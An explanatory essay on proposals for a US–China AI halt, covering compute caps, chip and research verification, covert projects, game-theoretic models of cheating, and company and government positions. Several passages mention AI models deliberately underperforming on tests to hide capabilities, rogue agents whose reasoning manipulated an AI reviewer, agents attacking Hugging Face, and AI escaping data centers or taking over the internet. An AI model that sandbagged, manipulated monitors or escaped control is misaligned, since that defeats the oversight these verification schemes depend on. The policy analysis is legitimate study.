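*AI 2040* also describes a Plan B in which the United States, without a deal, sabotages China's AI program, according to the Japanese site Timewell. This would restrict chips and training in only one country. American companies could use the extra time to make their models safer, but the sabotage would not force them to, and China could retaliate. The MIRI draft also permits sabotage, but only to enforce rules that apply to everyone.

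### What each plan permits

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Allowed, with large clusters under monitoring | Allowed |
| Training new general-purpose models | Only small ones, with approved methods | None at first, then up to a rising ceiling |
| AGI | Forbidden in practice | Allowed from the 2030s, in guarded data centers |
| Superintelligence | Forbidden until it is safe, possibly for decades | Forbidden until about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
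| Research on general-purpose algorithms | Restricted or forbidden | Allowed, but companies must publish it |
| Making AI chips | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed, for licensed data centers only |
| If the agreement fails | A country that leaves gives up its large clusters | Each side destroys the data centers it built during the deal |

The plans also differ in what they measure. Inspectors can count operations while a model trains, but to enforce Plan A's ceiling they need to know how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but point out that nobody can confidently predict them before training. A developer could therefore exceed the ceiling by accident, and a model that performed badly on purpose could hide the mistake. Plan A reduces this risk by keeping models in data centers they should not be able to escape. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks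 the world would face roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it adopted the plan.

A compute cap is easier to check, but compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate every year.

### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient each year. After t years, a training run of C operations achieves as much as a run of

C × gᵗ

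operations would have achieved at the start. Scher and colleagues use g = 3. After three years the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is more than the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. To keep the cap as strict as it was, governments would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

The limit on unregistered chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but after three years of algorithmic progress they could get the same result in 27 days. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and after about two and a half years they would have to register every H100. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The draft also restricts chip design, because better chips would make a secret data center smaller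 and reduce its power use. They would not weaken the cap itself, because it counts operations.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and others, and it describes a period when people still did almost all AI research. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, the factor after three years would be 8, and at five times a year it would be 125. If AI has doubled the pace of this research, algorithms now become nine times as efficient each year, and the factor would be 729. But a halt would slow progress, because researchers could no longer run large experiments, and some improvements help only in very large runs, which would be illegal. For a world that enforces the cap, the factor of 27 could be much too high or much too low, depending on how well AI can find better algorithms using small experiments.

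The draft's cap was set for the algorithms of mid-2025. If progress has continued at threefold a year, algorithms are now about four times as efficient as they were in August 2025, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft lets its technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

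### Why research limits are the harder part

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them here. If researchers kept improving algorithms, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Governments could see gradual progress coming, but a sudden advance might give no warning. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Researchers might also find a different way to build AI that needs few chips, in which case a compute cap would hardly matter.

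Research is much harder to restrict than chips because it needs no conspicuous factory, and anyone can copy a result once it exists. The line between legal and illegal research is also unclear. For example, a cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. The draft would leave such cases to a special division, which would have to keep up with a field that changes every month.

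American law is another obstacle. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons has been legally secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case over a publication's plan to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have led to a decision, but the government dropped it. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does, and much of the information it would restrict is already in textbooks.

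AI agents make it harder to stop AGI from being built. The draft suggests that it might be feasible to track a large share of the top researchers because there are so few of them. But a small group with a capable open model could soon do work that once took a large team. Governments would then have to watch what people do with their models as well as where the experts work.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes companies publish their algorithms. A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to race for it, and other countries can see what everyone is working on. An international consortium would decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. But Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if a country abandoned the deal, it could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. Even if both sides destroyed their new data centers,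 everyone would still know what they had learned.

The MIRI approach is safer if governments can stop most of the research. If they can't, secret groups might have much better algorithms than anyone else knows, and the official cap would be too high without anyone noticing. Publication avoids that problem but gives every hidden project the latest methods. Under either plan, governments can slow research by limiting the compute available for experiments, which is easier to enforce than a ban on ideas. Limiting compute works only as long as researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas are good.

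## Could a halt be verified, and cheating caught in time?

The United States and China would not trust each other to obey such limits, so each would need to verify the other's compliance and get the results early enough to act on them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: making sure that chips in known data centers do only permitted work, bringing every new chip into such a data center, and finding hidden chips. They expect governments could already control known data centers and new chips, if necessary by switching off the data centers and stopping chip production. They are much less confident about hidden chips, because smaller clusters are harder to find and better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous.

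### Counting the chips

The simplest way to keep track of chips needs no new technology. Each country lists its data centers and the AI chips in them. Foreign inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that countries could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Moving scattered chips into monitored buildings would take longer, because it might require building more space first.

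New chips are easier to track because inspectors could follow each one from the factory. Older chips are harder because no government kept a record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified which buildings the chips are in for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Future smuggling should be harder with inspectors in every factory, a much stronger system than export controls. But the chips already smuggled into China are still a problem, because its government could leave some of them out when it lists its chips.

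A chip's location could also be checked remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometers away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take at least two years to make chips that could resist tampering by a determined government. It might be quicker to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

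### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it is computing. In "compute accounting", the operator records what its chips did, and inspectors check the record. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A low compute cap makes this very demanding. The limit in MIRI's draft is 10²⁴ FLOP. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as in the earlier calculation, a run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so the operator could complete the run in one month using 4% of them, if inspectors could not account for that share. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to hide the data center's entire output for almost four months to complete a run at the limit.

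The most direct check is to repeat some of the declared work on other computers and compare the results. That requires the operator's code and data, which companies and governments want to keep secret, so both sides would have to trust the place where the inspectors repeat the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for rivals who do not trust each other's chips. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and computers with no outside connection would check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar recording device, which so far exists only as a schematic design.

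Power sensors are less intrusive because they sit outside the chip and need no access to anyone's code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached one to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded its readings for 23.4 hours. Software learned the pattern of permitted work in those readings and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had mixed in with permitted work on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

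This is a very good result for one chip running a small model, but in a data center with 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The check could also fail without warning if the operator had tampered with the original recordings of permitted work. Kimpson did not test the check against an operator who studied the software and adapted to it.

Recognizing a type of work is also easier than measuring how much of it was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide behind a given power reading. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the declared capacity of the machines, so the reading alone would rule out very little. Under the strictest conditions, which included repeating the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%, which is still more than the 4% in the example above.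 Power sensors could therefore support the other checks but not replace them, at least under a cap as low as MIRI's.

A cruder solution is to limit network speed. Large training runs need fast links, but a model that answers questions in text sends out very little data. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips and only a slow link from the group to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The slow links would make large training runs across many groups inefficient, but researchers could still do small experiments within one group.

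| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Chip registers, inspectors and cameras | Available now, if countries grant access |
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Available now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Tested on small numbers of chips |
| Repeating declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
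| Recording all network traffic | Designs and early pilot equipment |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, plus about a year to fit |
| Chips that certify which program they ran | Works on single chips, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands |

The last row describes "confidential computing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia has suggested it will support confidential computing for groups of chips in a later generation.

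Verification technology has progressed slowly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten still put the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Amodo, a hardware company that also hosted Kimpson's experiment, describes work on pilot equipment in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, along with a red team that will try to defeat the equipment and publish any failures. If the US and China agreed to a halt this winter, they would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and off switches.

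### Finding what nobody declared

None of these methods works in a building that inspectors don't know about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and both are available today. A treaty could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

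Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Inspectors could interview leading researchers and the officials most likely to know about a secret project. Lie detectors are unreliable, but even a weak signal might help inspectors decide where to look next. Inspectors would also need the right to search a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention grants such a right in principle, but no country has ever used it.

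How long a project stays secret depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. If 500 people know, the chance that someone reports it within a year is about 92%. If only 20 know, it is less than 10%, and after five years it is still about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why automated research is such a problem for verification. A project that leaves most of its research to AI needs fewer people, and an offer of asylum, which might persuade a person to report the project, would not persuade an AI agent.

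### Checking limits on research

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research. Much of this research is hard to detect. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing whether an idea also works in large models takes more chips, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

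AI companies would be the easiest to monitor because everyone knows where they are. An AI could read all their code and report only possible violations to inspectors, so that the inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies could also register research plans in advance. This would prevent accidental violations, and a company caught doing unregistered research could not easily claim it was a mistake. Inspectors could work full-time in the companies' offices, as they do at American nuclear power plants. It would be cheaper to have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research was going on, but Scher expects this would not work against a skilled cheat.

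Someone would have to prove to foreign inspectors that the AI reviewer had seen all the code, and the reviewer would have to resist manipulation. Investigators of OpenAI's July incident used an AI to analyze the rogue agents' reasoning and found that the reasoning often swayed it.

One of Scher's most useful proposals is to review the code of every training run on a monitored cluster. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would then want a large cluster to train a model with it, and inspectors there would notice the unfamiliar algorithm. The inspectors could do nothing if the group trained the model on hidden chips too, but the group would have far less compute.

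Governments would also have to check what people ask existing models to do. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the uses that companies already scan for, but much harder to prove to another country that the scan covers everything. Inspectors could test models for improvements that nobody can explain, although a model might detect the test and deliberately perform below its ability.

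The legal force of a ban might achieve more than any of these checks. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and investors avoid serious crimes. Scher calls this figure speculative, and it would depend on credible enforcement. The pace of the remaining research would also depend on who was doing it. A handful of academics would probably make slow progress, but a government with hidden data centers and a model that can do research would need very few human experts.

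### How much could a covert project hide?

A large data center is recognizable mainly by its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found all those above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones. The training times below assume the same speed per chip as before and fast connections between the chips.

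| Hidden H100s | What an outsider could see | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary cooling | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unless someone disguises it | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Very difficult to hide | 3 hours | 28 hours |

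Electricity records would help investigators find hidden data centers, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden if a government actively concealed it. Their rough upper limit for a hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number that investigators might be unable to trace.

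Even the container could therefore exceed MIRI's limit within a few months. But the draft sets that limit far below the frontier, so that a violation does not immediately lead to superintelligence. To build superintelligence, a covert project would have to surpass the best existing models with a small fraction of the chips companies now use.

Because of this shortage, Plan A estimates that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade. In the plan's scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The estimate assumes that compute is a key driver of progress and that few new algorithms leak to the project. The project could take much less time if good AI researchers can manage with few experiments, or if it steals an advanced model. The AI Futures Project calls the estimate its best guess but is very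 uncertain about it.

A hidden project is also more dangerous if everyone else has stopped improving their AI. Under Plan A, the monitored companies would keep improving their models for several years, so a hidden project with 100,000 chips might never catch up. The same project could eventually have the most capable AI in the world if a complete halt lasted decades.

### A halt has its own response window

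The formula for the response window after a dangerous AI appears, W = H − (D + C + A), also works for a halt. In a breakout, one country advances past the agreed limits, and H is the time from the start of the breakout until that country overtakes the other. The other country has to detect the breakout (D), choose a response (C) and carry it out (A) within that time. It could impose sanctions, attack the hidden site or restart its own AI program.

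Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled how H changes during a halt. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader:

follower's progress per month = own research + 10.6% of the gap

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it must make most of the final progress itself. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

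A simpler version, in which the speed of the follower's own research is constant, shows the effect in one equation. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

For u = 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2. If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months.

If both countries stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, about as fast as the United Nations says the compute for training frontier models has grown over the past decade. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has to improve the same model.

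| Month of the halt in which cheating starts | Time to reach the leader's frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a breakout, governments need three months to agree on a response, and engineers need one month to restart the leader's program. At the start of the halt, this eight-month process would finish with four months to spare. A year into the halt, the margin would be about two and a half weeks, and after two years the response would come more than two months late. The two countries' published models would not have changed in that time.

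This window is still far longer than the days or hours people might have after a superintelligence escapes. Governments can also estimate it beforehand and use the estimate to set a deadline for inspectors to find a violation. A deadline that was short enough in the first month would be too long two years later.

### When would cheating pay?

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to cooperate, and gives each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other restarts its program and both end up racing.

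Inspectors make findings at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find nothing within a window of w months is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw))

This works out to m ≥ 0.383 / w. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings per month. Cooperation adds 1.5 to the payoff from racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Monitoring at that rate can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, and it includes the time inspectors need to notice the cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation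 adds.

| Change to the example | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader could expect 55% of the control after a race, instead of half | Month 10.8 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | Month 25.5 |
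| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

In the example with cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month halt would end before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research makes the halt safer, so cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Gan's simulation suggests it cuts the risk during a 36-month halt by 32%. Applying that reduction to the game shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

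At the start, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so an agreement between close rivals needs very good monitoring from the first day. Halving the cost would make that agreement possible by shortening the critical window to 3.45 months.

At the start of the halt, Gan's minimum level of monitoring would deter a government that weighs the outcomes as Gan does, but it would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. A reckless leader who tried anyway would therefore succeed about two times in three. To reduce that chance to 10%, monitoring would have to cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

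The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks. In the underlying scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and with risks that high the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, so an agreement could come too early. An agreement could also last too long, because by month 10.4 the window is too short.

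### Rules in only one country

Gan's model also estimates the danger of racing and of different kinds of restraint:

risk per month = (danger of the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level by about 64%. Without pacing, the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

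If the leader limits its own monthly risk, slowing down whenever it gets too high, that chance falls to 65%. A waiting period before the leader may use new models for research reduces it to 68%. But when the follower keeps racing, the overall risk, meaning the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, rises from 80% to 97% under the risk limit and to 87% under the waiting period. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up while knowing much less about safety. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly, with 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety throughout, lowers the overall risk to 41%.

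A mutual halt with safety research lowers the risk to 27% if it lasts one year and to 7% if it lasts two. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop the other's. If both countries complete it, the risk after a two-year halt is 79%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on what the first country to finish does afterwards.

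### How far can anyone trust these dates?

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and there is no evidence for the values given to survival and control. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a country that starts cheating cannot later stop, and that the leader's window is 12 months. If a secret program in the leading country also got faster as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave it a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

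The definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. A breakout counts as successful as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier, even though the leader could restart and retake the lead. In the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader restarts with more compute and reaches the top level first, in month 39.6. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because the follower can use it for a devastating cyberattack.

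Gan's follower also uses its whole normal research program to cheat, which inspectors would probably notice. If it could use only a hidden 1.5% of its chips, its own research would run at about 12% of the usual speed, because speed grows with the square root of compute. By the simpler formula, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, provided it could still copy the leader's ideas as quickly. That is much less than the decade in Plan A, but the follower would only have to match an old model rather than reach an intelligence explosion.

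In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. The limit on chip production in MIRI's draft could make that happen. Plan A keeps adding compute and includes a pause of about five years. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation lasts less than two years, so a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, strong safety commitments or a slower build-up of chips.

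## Would companies and governments agree to a halt?

In Gan's example, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, and the problem is keeping them from cheating. Real governments may not share that preference. A government that expects to win the race and thinks superintelligence is fairly safe could reject a halt even if inspectors were certain to catch every violation.

### Which beliefs make restraint stable

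Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between halting and racing to superintelligence. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the race gets 100 and the loser gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A mutual halt is worth 60 to each, because people keep today's AI and avoid the danger. All of these values are invented.

Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, since rivals in a hurry take less care. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

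| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B halts, A gets 90 by racing and 60 by halting. If B races, A gets 48 by racing and 18 by halting. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 48, although each would get 60 if both halted. Gan's payoffs have the same structure, known as a prisoner's dilemma, which is why the agreement in that model needs inspections and a believable threat to restart.

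The game changes if the chance of catastrophe is 50% with one country racing and 60% with two.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

If B halts, A now prefers to halt as well, because racing alone is worth only 50. A mutual halt is therefore stable without any punishment. But if B races, A still prefers to race. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and are tempted to chase hares alone. Trust matters a great deal here. If c is the chance that B halts, A should halt when

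60c + 10(1 − c) ≥ 50c + 24(1 − c)

which works out to c ≥ 58%. Verification helps because it gives each side a reason to believe that the other will comply.

Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, a mutual halt at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. Racing alone is then worth 100(1 − p), where p is the chance that it ends in catastrophe, so a mutual halt is stable when p is at least 40%. The threshold depends on how much the country values winning compared with a halt. It would fall to 10% if a halt were worth 90, and rise to 70% if a halt were worth 30.

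A confident leader is harder to persuade. If A has a 90% chance of winning, a race without a catastrophe is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 to A on average. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, that falls to 73.6, which is still more than the 60 from a mutual halt. A would refuse even a perfectly verified agreement unless it believed that a race between the two carried a risk of about 35% or more.

A halt requires both countries to take the danger seriously. If country A accepts the higher estimate of the risk and country B accepts the lower one, B will race, and A will race too once it realizes that B will.

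Companies face similar choices, but a government can punish those that break a halt. In the first table, a penalty worth more than 30 points would make a halt stable. No authority can punish the United States or China in the same way.

### What the companies have asked for

The 2023 open letter asked companies to pause for at least six months, but they carried on. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes the letter's failure to competition between the companies, the need for returns on very expensive training, and China's progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not have used the extra time to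 study those dangers.

The companies' positions began to shift in the summer of 2026. Anthropic called for an option to pause in June, and in July the employees asked in their letter for the ability to pace AI. In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

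The essay proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators working inside them roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The other leading companies replied within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these replies set any limits. Altman did make one costly decision, announcing that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

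On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He asked Congress for a slowdown instead, including a waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research.

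The payoff table helps explain this position. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At that risk, racing alone is worth 75 in the example and a mutual halt only 60. A company leader with those values would want rivals bound by the same rules before giving up much. Amodei also thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, which makes a long halt look even less attractive.

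### Do they mean it?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued similarly in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that big companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

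Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases show how little a general endorsement commits a company to, though they don't prove that Hassabis was insincere, since Google could have trained much of that series before September.

Other critics think the companies want weak rules to prevent strong ones. Their best evidence is a draft bill Anthropic circulated among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users. The bill would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI. After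 the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and the company would revise it.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the November essay very good but said Anthropic should be judged on its actions. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Bullock notes the leaked draft is the only federal bill the company has promoted and predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation. Anthropic could easily prove him wrong by supporting one of the bills now before Congress. Until it does, the draft is better evidence of how much government control the company would accept than the essays are.

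The money at stake makes it hard for any company to stop alone. Anthropic went public on November 19, and its first day of trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month. He returned within two weeks. A halt would threaten Nvidia's sales much more directly than the loss of one executive.

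A halt that applied to everyone would cost each company less than halting alone. Companies could keep selling their existing models without losing customers to a rival with a better one, and they would save the billions they now spend on training. But antitrust law may forbid American companies to agree among themselves to restrict output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

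### Washington

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to end public access to two frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted the controls at the end of the month. The administration also asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. These measures affected how companies release models but left them free to train new ones.

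President Donald Trump opposes slowing that work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also wondered when an industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them.

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google and Meta. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called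 the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and it doesn't limit capabilities or the speed of research. At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump has since become a little more open to rules. Reuters reported that in early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A White House task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

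Someone who thinks that the danger is a hoax and that the winner takes everything is like the confident leader in the example. Evidence of danger or evidence that China could win might change that person's mind, but better verification would not.

### Beijing

A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's September proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). China wants AI in 90% of its key industrial sectors by 2030 and supports its AI industry with hundreds of billions in state-led funds. Yet when President Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

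The visit produced two small agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel could keep either country from blaming the other for an attack by a rogue AI, but it does not restrict research. On the last day, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

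China's reply to Amodei leaves open whether it would accept an equal halt. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips, so his offer would have left China behind. Even an equal halt would keep China in second place, so it is probably worth less to China than to the United States. But a country that expects to lose the race has more reason to want it stopped. In the example, racing with a 10% chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe is worth only about 22, so a halt that China valued at much less than 60 could still leave it better off.

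IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the new dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. This seems sensible because neither side would have to promise a halt yet.

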